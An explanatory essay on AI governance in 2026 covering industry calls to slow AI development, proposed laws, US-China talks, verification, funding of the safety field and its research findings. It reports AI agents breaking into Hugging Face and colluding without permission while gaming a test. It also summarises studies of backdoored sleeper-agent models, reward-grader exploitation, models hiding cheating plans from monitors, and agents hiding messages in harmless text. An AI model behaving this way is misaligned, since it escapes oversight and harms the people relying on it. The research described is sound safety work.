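In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They feared that AI which automates AI research could improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...", and that the world also lacks "the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, so that a slowdown would be possible if people wanted one, but they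 didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

The statement supports two of the five views, because its signatories blame competition for the speed of AI development and also worry about the machines it may produce. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

### The autumn of 2026

On 12 September Amodei went further and said that the companies must slow down. He was worried that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months if its abilities grew and its alignment didn't improve. Within hours, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed on the need to slow down. Musk and Demis Hassabis,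 a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also backed the idea.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second is hard partly because competition law treats many agreements between rivals to hold back a product as cartels. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would therefore need the government's support.

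President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Instead, he brought company heads to the White House on 29 September to sign an accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. Basu describes it as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Amodei called the accord a start.

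Like the Biological Weapons Convention, an accord of this kind is weak because it has no penalty for violations. It is a little stronger in one respect, because outside evaluators could notice if a company broke it.

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, the companies tried again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined five elements of a possible law, and Stanton (2026) gives the details in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

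- Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a leading model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test these models, and the government can block their training or release.
- Evaluators work inside every leading company.
- A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

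For the speed limit, Amodei suggested a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put it at 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days and normally uses it right away to help build the next one. With a 90-day wait, the new model could help for only the last 30 days, and the company would have to rely on its weaker predecessor until then. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, which is a much smaller burden but also a much weaker limit, since the new model could still help for 106 of the 120 days.

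Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own proposal on the same day. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and proof from companies that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. They warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

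VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks of such appeals had produced no new laws. Congress has moved slowly on AI for years. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, but ABC News reports that little followed. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but one political scientist told Stanton that he expects Trump to veto anything they pass.

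The latest agreement between the two leading rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, concerns codebreaking. VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. According to The New York Times, the US National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks, but they didn't announce a pause.

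The companies could agree quickly to keep a dangerous discovery secret because secrecy costs them few sales and neither would gain by letting criminals read its customers' messages. Their agreement is much closer to the ozone case than to an agreement on speed, which would require each to give up some competitive advantage to the other.

### Do the companies mean it?

Martin reads the September appeals as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. That is strictly an assurance game, in which honest reports from evaluators might be enough to get both to slow down. If each company would cheat even when it trusted the other to cooperate, a law needs penalties too.

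Amodei seems to want both evaluators and a law. He insists that the law bind everyone, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. That would make restraint what Yudkowsky called a unanimous strategy, one that works only if everyone follows it. A law can make unanimity much easier to achieve within one country.

Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, asked in September why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission. The usual answer is that slowing down alone achieves little. But that answer also suits a company that doesn't want to slow down, since it can keep calling for restraint while it waits for others to go first.

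The steps each company has taken alone are therefore better evidence than its statements. Anthropic has let outside evaluators in, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. It says that no incident prompted the delay. Altman said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though according to Basu it was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. These steps involve some sacrifice, but they are small compared with a slowdown of a year or two. That fits equally well with the claim that companies can manage only a little restraint alone and with the suspicion that they want only a little.

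Sacks calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that only large companies can afford. A company that adapts a small model for hospitals couldn't pay for a team of resident inspectors.

Amodei's principles are about the most capable models, and the waiting period would most hurt the company with the best one, so this objection is weaker than it would be against a law that covered every model. It is stronger in the case of a newcomer that is about to catch up with the leaders and has to pay for the same inspections out of a much smaller income. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about small models too, because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

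Amodei also rejects two provisions that might be expected in a law written to favour AI companies. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm. That counts against the charge of regulatory capture, although his proposals are in an essay, not a bill, and lobbyists would have plenty of time to change the details.

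Other critics accept the danger but distrust those warning of it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading company has reason to favor a rule that slows everyone equally, because it would stay ahead.

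Amodei believes that a careful company at the front of the field can pull others towards better practice, which he calls a "race to the top". He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies often then take an interest in the practice. Mowshowitz thinks this works to some extent. But he objects that a company that races to set a good example also makes its rivals race, and he thinks Anthropic's example isn't good enough to justify that.

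The history of the ozone treaty suggests that motives may matter less than this argument assumes. DuPont opposed limits on its chemicals for years, then supported an international treaty once it could expect to profit from the substitutes. Its support helped, and the ozone layer is recovering. A company's selfish reason for backing a rule doesn't make the rule bad, but it does mean that someone else should write it, as governments did with this treaty.

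The statements by company heads are thus moderately good evidence for the collective-action view. People who only pretended to want a slowdown would risk getting permanent inspectors and a government veto by asking for them, though this risk was small while the president was calling such limits a conspiracy.

His opposition also shows a limit of that view. The United States has authority over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, so it could end a race among them as it once ended competition between steamboat owners. It hasn't done so, largely because the people in charge doubt the danger is serious. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the alarm was "becoming a panic". Better evidence about AI systems might change his mind, but more trust between the companies wouldn't.

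Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. Senator Mark Warner similarly told reporters that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment". The break-in at Hugging Face was such a moment for the companies but not for Congress.

### Washington and Beijing

A slowdown that included both the United States and China would require an agreement. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three summits in 2026. Nobody signed anything after the first, in Beijing in May, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that at the second, in Washington in September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and a White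 House fact sheet describes a hotline for reporting incidents. China's written account says that the two sides can continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

The third summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump mentioned guardrails afterwards but gave no details. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Neither government has promised in writing to slow any of its work on AI.

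Nuclear arms control began with a modest step, a hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union. They set it up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis and five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar hotline for AI could let American officials warn China early that an American system had escaped, which would make China less likely to mistake the system's cyberattack for one ordered by the US government.

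Each side is preparing for the other to keep racing. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened limits on advanced chip sales to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Amodei supports such limits. He would slow American companies by law and Chinese ones by denying them chips, access to foreign data centres and the chance to copy American models. If this worked, the United States would have a larger lead and could be more cautious. But nonproliferation imposed on China gives it little reason to accept limits of its own. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a large gap can tempt the trailing state to race while the leader pauses.

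### What an inspector would have to check

In 1963, a year after coming close to nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. The ban covered only tests that each could detect from far away. It left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes without visiting the site, and the two sides could not agree on how many visits to allow. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three.

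One encouraging lesson for AI is that verification doesn't have to be perfect. In the prisoner's dilemma between companies A and B, two careful companies get 3 each, a company that rushes alone gets 4, and two that rush get 1 each. In a repeated version, they choose again every month, with a 10% chance each month that the contest ends. If A rushes in secret, it gets 4 a month until B finds out, and 1 a month afterwards because both then rush. A comes out ahead only if it can hide its cheating for at least 11 months. But if AI moves faster and the chance that the contest ends is 20% a month, hiding it for 5 months is enough. Inspectors can therefore miss a good deal as long as they find cheating soon enough, and they have to find it sooner as AI speeds up.

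Evaluators inside a company could quickly see how much computing power it uses for research and whether it starts using a new model before the waiting period ends. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Someone would still have to decide which models count as "significantly" more capable.

Checking across a border is harder. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese one in California, could learn secrets worth billions, and a similar objection blocked inspections of biological laboratories in 2001. Engineers might get around it with devices that confirm how much training a group of chips has done without revealing anything about the model. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools of this general kind. People who say the missing piece is technical therefore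 have a good case, but the research they want is about checking what humans are doing rather than about alignment.

Some proposals need alignment research as well. Altman and Brockman want companies to prove that their safeguards work before they cross a threshold, and Amodei wants governments to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. An inspector can confirm that a company waited 90 days by reading its records, but confirming that the model is then safe requires a test that a deceptive model can't pass. METR's review of Anthropic suggests that nobody has one. Without such a test, a government could still agree to a fixed delay, but it couldn't tell when to end a delay meant to last until AI is safe.

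Better tools don't guarantee an agreement either. Seismologists learned to tell small explosions from earthquakes, and in 1996 the United Nations adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests, with a worldwide network to monitor it. That network has since detected all six tests that North Korea announced. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never come into force.

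## What each view recommends

Governments have to set budgets before anyone has settled which of the five views is right. A government that accepted only one view would do roughly the following.

| View | What to fund | What to regulate | Who should lead | What it neglects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI amplifies faults in institutions | Early-warning measures, and capable courts and agencies | How fast organisations deploy AI, and decisions that nobody can reverse | Existing regulators, with help from social scientists | A system that can get around a delay |
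| Ordinary policy can manage AI | Defences for hospitals, schools and power grids, and research on how criminals use AI | Harmful uses, sector by sector | Agencies that already oversee each sector | Harms that leave no time to learn, and models that nobody can recall |
| Competition is the main danger | Ways to check that rivals keep agreements | The pace of development, with the same rules for every leading company | National governments, then diplomats | What researchers must learn while the race slows |
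| AI is one of several man-made risks | Food reserves, disease detection, backup systems and work to prevent war | Weak points that many dangers share | Emergency planners and international bodies | A danger that adapts to the defences |
| AI is a new kind of problem | Alignment research and tests for hidden aims | Training of the most capable models, perhaps with a ban | Technical researchers, with governments to enforce limits | Harm from AI that obeys its owner |

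Supporters of one view would usually fund work that another view neglects. Diplomats who win a two-year slowdown need researchers to use the time, and researchers who learn to align a system with its owner need lawmakers to decide how much power the owner may have. An undecided government therefore has a good reason to fund work recommended by several views at once, though it can't adopt every measure because some undo each other.

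### Measures that most views support

Almost everyone wants companies to report incidents, though for different reasons. People who trust ordinary policy want evidence of real harm before they restrict anything. People who worry about an AI race want to know whether a rival is keeping its promises. Those who see AI as a new kind of problem want to study small failures before a large one happens.

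Aviation has a tested model for reporting mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI company that expects a lawsuit after every disclosure has much less reason to be open, so lawmakers would have to decide which reports to protect.

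Proponents of most views also support outside audits, but they mean different things by "audit". If the danger comes from haste, an auditor should check whether the company finished its tests and who overruled the testers. If it comes from the machine, the auditor has to examine the model, which takes rarer skills and deeper access. At the grid company, an auditor reviewing procedures would have found the testers' request for three more months, but might have missed the hidden faults. Transparency rules raise the same difficulty, since a company can publish a long safety policy without disclosing anything about the models it uses internally.

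Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases also have wide support. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives some of the reasons in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), which considers what could make the arrival of human-level AI go very badly. Software companies have had little reason to fix security flaws, because a flaw costs them nothing until somebody exploits it, and even then other people often bear the cost. Many hospitals and city halls can't afford staff to install every update. AI agents could make fixing flaws and installing updates much cheaper. Barak also wants early detection of viruses, faster vaccines and better protective equipment, all of which would help in a natural pandemic as well.

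Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort defences by when they act. To counter AI-faked videos of a candidate, for example, a government can make them a crime to deter attempts, help voters recognise them, and in an extreme case rerun the election. They think work on advanced AI has focused too much on changing or restricting the models. In climate policy, by comparison, about 27% of the money goes on adapting to warming instead of preventing it.

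Barak also includes technical safety research among the measures that help in most of his scenarios. A government can't safely use AI to guard its networks or oversee its officials until it can trust the AI. Alignment research is therefore useful even to someone who worries more about dictators than about AI itself.

### Open release or restriction

A company releases a model openly when it publishes the *weights*, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run and alter the model. According to Bernardi and colleagues, this can speed up innovation, spread power over decisions, weaken monopolies and let outsiders examine the model. But people have also used open models to make sexual images of children, and of real people who did not consent. Small teams can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards.

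People who trust ordinary policy lean towards open release, and those who fear misaligned machines lean towards restriction. They disagree partly about resilience and nonproliferation, but the choice also depends on how long a restriction can last. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later, another company said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that takes $100 million to train today would take $1 million in four years, which many criminal gangs could afford. Restrictions on release would then delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few years.

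Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the long run, so he would put at least as much effort into equipping defenders as into blocking attackers. He is less sure that defenders will have the advantage with biological weapons, because some would-be attackers may lack only the knowledge, so he accepts limits on what models will answer to allow time for DNA screening and other physical barriers.

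This looks like a better approach than a general rule for or against openness. For each new ability, a regulator could ask whether defenders can use it sooner than attackers, and how long defenders need to prepare. Doubt should count in favour of waiting, because a company that waits too long loses only time, but nobody can recall weights published too early. The argument for waiting becomes much weaker once other developers have published equally capable models.

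Companies can also run a model on their own computers and let everyone use it without publishing its weights. Barak wants to keep the best models widely available, with strong safeguards and monitoring. He imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who wants an American model's help. The officer may as well try if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but trying becomes dangerous if the company might detect the plan.

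This arrangement gives many people access and lets the company fix mistakes later. But the company still controls the model. It can also see its customers' questions, unless it adopts something like Barak's suggestion that only AI monitors with strict rules should read them. OpenAI, one of Barak's employers, makes much of its money this way.

### Wide distribution or central control

Barak worries most that a few unelected people, or AI itself, could end up ruling everyone else. Limiting advanced models to governments and trusted companies would make a terrorist attack less likely, but would give those insiders a large advantage over everyone else. He worries that a government could tell AI tax inspectors to pursue its opponents, and that the inspectors would never leak, resign or blow the whistle.

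He tells a story in which one understandable decision after another leads to disaster:

1. Voters blame AI for job losses, and companies build fewer data centres.
2. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their most profitable clients.
3. Terrorists use AI in a serious attack, and the US government panics and stops the general release of new models.
4. Only AI laboratories and security agencies now have the best models, and the public hears rumours about them.
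5. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret race.
6. One side comes to believe that it has a large but temporary lead, and is tempted to strike first.

In this story, restricting the models makes another terrorist attack less likely and a great war more likely. All six steps would have to happen, which is less likely than any one of them happening, and one could write an equally plausible story in which open release leads to a pandemic. But the story shows why officials may increase the total danger if they judge a measure only by the danger it was meant to reduce.

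To illustrate the same point with invented figures, suppose that wide access carries a 4% chance of a catastrophic attack and a 1% chance of a lasting tyranny, while central control carries a 1% chance of attack and a 5% chance of tyranny. Central control would cut the risk of attack by three quarters but raise the total risk from 5% to 6%. If courts, legislators and journalists could watch the people in control well enough to reduce the chance of tyranny from 5% to 2%, the total would fall to 3%. The case for central control therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can hold those people to account.

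A pause can also reduce one danger and worsen another. If companies must stop training new models but can keep selling old ones, they may compete harder for customers before the pause ends. Inspectors with enough access to catch secret training would themselves hold a lot of power. A pause could protect the leading companies, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that already had nuclear weapons. Barak still wants research on verification, and he would keep a verified pause as an option.

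The conflict is less severe if a government restricts the use of a model but spreads information about it. The government could limit who runs a model that helps design viruses, and require the company to tell legislators and the public what the model can do, who uses it and what has gone wrong. Barak would also give legislators, courts and journalists strong AI of their own, because they may otherwise be too slow to check an executive branch that uses it. Some conflict would remain, since the details that help outsiders judge a model can also help rivals copy it.

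Much of Barak's plan relies on AI systems that monitor other AI systems. He thinks today's models fail by misreading their task or pursuing it too eagerly, not by covertly pursuing an unrelated aim. If so, a model assigned to monitor another has no reason to conspire with it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face partly fit his description, because they were trying to score well on their test. But hundreds of them also worked together without permission. If monitors did the same, the company's safeguards and the public's would fail together. It is alignment researchers' job to find out whether monitors would do this.

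### How large the field is

In 2025, organisations that specialise in AI safety employed roughly 1,100 people full-time, up from about 400 in 2022. Around 600 did technical work and 500 worked on policy, forecasting and advocacy. These estimates leave out many academics and Chinese researchers who do similar work, sometimes under another name.

Funding has grown much faster than staff. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). The estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $1.85 billion from all listed funders in 2026, up from $0.57 billion the year before. These totals count some money twice as it passes from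 one fund to another, and they leave out what companies and governments spend on their own safety research.

Dividing $1.85 billion among 1,100 people would give each about $1.7 million. The field has surely grown since 2025, and some grants pay for computing or cover several years. Even so, Coefficient Giving believes there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Training researchers may therefore be more urgent than raising money.

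These sums are tiny compared with the cost of building AI. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five companies expect to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other infrastructure. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, expects to spend the least, at up to $88 billion. At $828 billion a year, the five companies together would spend $1.85 billion in about twenty hours. The comparison is rough because much of this infrastructure serves existing customers. The large gap also doesn't by itself show that safety research needs more money.

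Philanthropic funding for AI safety looks large compared with funding for other catastrophic risks. Carnegie Corporation of New York, the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, has given about $180 million to reduce nuclear dangers since 1983. Coefficient Giving committed nearly twice as much to AI safety in August 2026 alone. Its biosecurity grants are also growing and total more than $150 million so far in 2026, but they remain much smaller than its AI grants.

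Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) describes a competition in which nearly 500 applicants sought money for nuclear projects. The funders chose 12 and gave them $5.44 million. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the promising proposals totaled more than $68 million. Funding the remaining promising proposals would have taken less than 4% of the grants expected for AI safety this year.

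Governments pay for most arms control and public health, so philanthropic spending is a poor measure of the total effort. Still, a donor who thinks war between great powers would make AI more dangerous has a strong reason to look at those rejected proposals. A donor who thinks misaligned AI is by far the largest risk could reasonably leave them to others.

The field's funding may soon depend on the companies it studies. The technology site TNW cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away a tenth of it each year, they would give twenty times what the listed funders expect to give in 2026. If the field relied on this money, a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budgets of people who scrutinise AI, and some of them might hesitate to recommend rules that would lower those prices.

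### What specialists have found

The best argument for a separate field is that it has found things that general risk researchers would probably have missed. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through ordinary safety training. One method, which penalised bad behaviour that testers had provoked, taught models to recognise the trigger better and so hide the behaviour.

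This result means that a regulator has only weak evidence from safety training that a model has no hidden habits. Other researchers at the company then found a partial remedy. They could tell almost perfectly when such a model was about to misbehave by examining its internal activity. This method might one day give operators an alarm that doesn't depend on what a model writes, though habits that researchers plant on purpose may be easier to detect than those that arise by accident.

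In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden aim. Its researchers trained a model to exploit the quirks of automated graders, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and four teams tried to discover this aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. The test was small, with four teams and one model, but it gives lawmakers who want outside audits some evidence about how much access auditors need.

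Also in 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that a model penalised for writing about its plans to cheat could learn to hide the plans and keep cheating. Google's accidental penalty later had a similar effect. This finding is more immediately useful because it gives developers a reason to avoid training that would stop their own monitors from detecting cheating.

A specialist in floods or bank failures would have had little reason to run any of these experiments. The experiments tested whether a machine might appear safe when it was not, which required people who could train large models and look inside them. But those people could draw on earlier work in computer security. In 2017, security researchers had planted a hidden trigger in an image-recognition system, which made it mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever the stop sign had a certain sticker on it.

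### Insularity and older safety engineering

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to treating AI safety as mainly about preventing extinction. They think this excludes researchers who want safe AI for other reasons and misleads the public about what the work involves. It may also lead people who reject predictions of catastrophe to oppose safety measures in general.

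The charge that the field is insular has some force, because people who share donors and websites can easily develop the same blind spots. Much of the field's discussion takes place on two websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. In July, an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that all the large donors except the OpenAI Foundation had been involved for a long time.

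Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to show how broad AI safety research is. The most common topic was how systems handle noisy or unusual data. Other papers dealt with inputs that attackers had altered, or with preventing machines that learn by trial and error from doing damage as they learn. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see this work as continuing what engineers have long done to make aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe. For instance, keeping a learning robot within safe limits draws on the same control theory used for other complex machines.

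Their search method partly explains their findings. They looked for AI papers containing words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", which brought in many papers on ordinary engineering. They left out forum posts and most unreviewed papers, where alignment researchers publish much of their work, and they stopped searching in November 2023, before companies used AI agents widely.

They also sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk, and the rarest was "undesirable behavior". Their leading examples were studies of whether an agent will accept correction and what happens when it can change its own code. So the papers had a lot about reliability and rather little about the problem that most worries people who see AI as a new kind of danger. This supports their claim that AI safety is a broad subject, but also suggests that the older disciplines would not have covered all of it on their own.

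Of those disciplines, security engineering and banking have methods better suited to a deceptive AI than most safety engineering does, because security engineers plan for intelligent opponents and banks plan for dishonest employees. Most safety engineers can assume that a valve works the same way whether or not someone is inspecting it.

Economists may be able to help as well. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) fear that models will develop aims of their own, but they take their remedy from the study of institutions. They would govern groups of AI agents with monitoring, rewards and sanctions, so that each agent does best by following the rules. This can work only to the extent that the monitors see what the agents are doing, and the paper warns of agents that hide messages in harmless-looking text.

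There is therefore a strong case for specialised research, but little reason for it to be done by a closed community. Funders could pay security engineers and accident investigators to work on alignment, and ask researchers to submit more of their results to reviewers who don't share their fears. Testing AI systems for hidden aims would still need people who work on little else.

### Does the field distract from present harms?

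Critics also commonly argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does through biased decisions, fake images and the loss of privacy. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a *Nature* editorial against talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from such articles. According to this argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. These effects supposedly leave less time and money for present harms.

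They find little evidence that it works this way. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Tobacco and energy executives gained influence over policy while playing dangers down, so technology executives have little need to warn of extinction to do the same. Companies also respond to embarrassing failures in their current products. Google took its image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures.

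The same year, the governor of California signed several laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues cite this as evidence that politicians haven't lost interest in present harms. The example is slightly dated, because he signed a different law on catastrophic risks in 2025. But he signed one on companion chatbots a few weeks later, so attention to one kind of harm evidently didn't rule out attention to the other.

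Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw concern away from present harms in three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present effects on society or about its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them worry more about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms.

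This is good evidence about individuals, who can easily worry about two things at once, but weaker evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A ministry that hires a specialist in deceptive AI may have to do without one in discrimination law. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some such trade-offs. For example, removing prejudice from training data may do little to prevent an AI takeover.

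Private grants for AI safety may compete less directly with work on AI's present harms. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so a dollar it moves to AI safety might otherwise have gone to those causes, not to research on biased algorithms.

Work on present harms can also reduce later risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that damage from existing systems may make other existential risks worse. For instance, voters who have seen many fake videos may not believe a genuine warning about an epidemic, so an agency that combats fake videos is also preparing for catastrophes. Where the two kinds of work compete, governments could publish how many staff and how much money they assign to each, so that the trade-off is visible.
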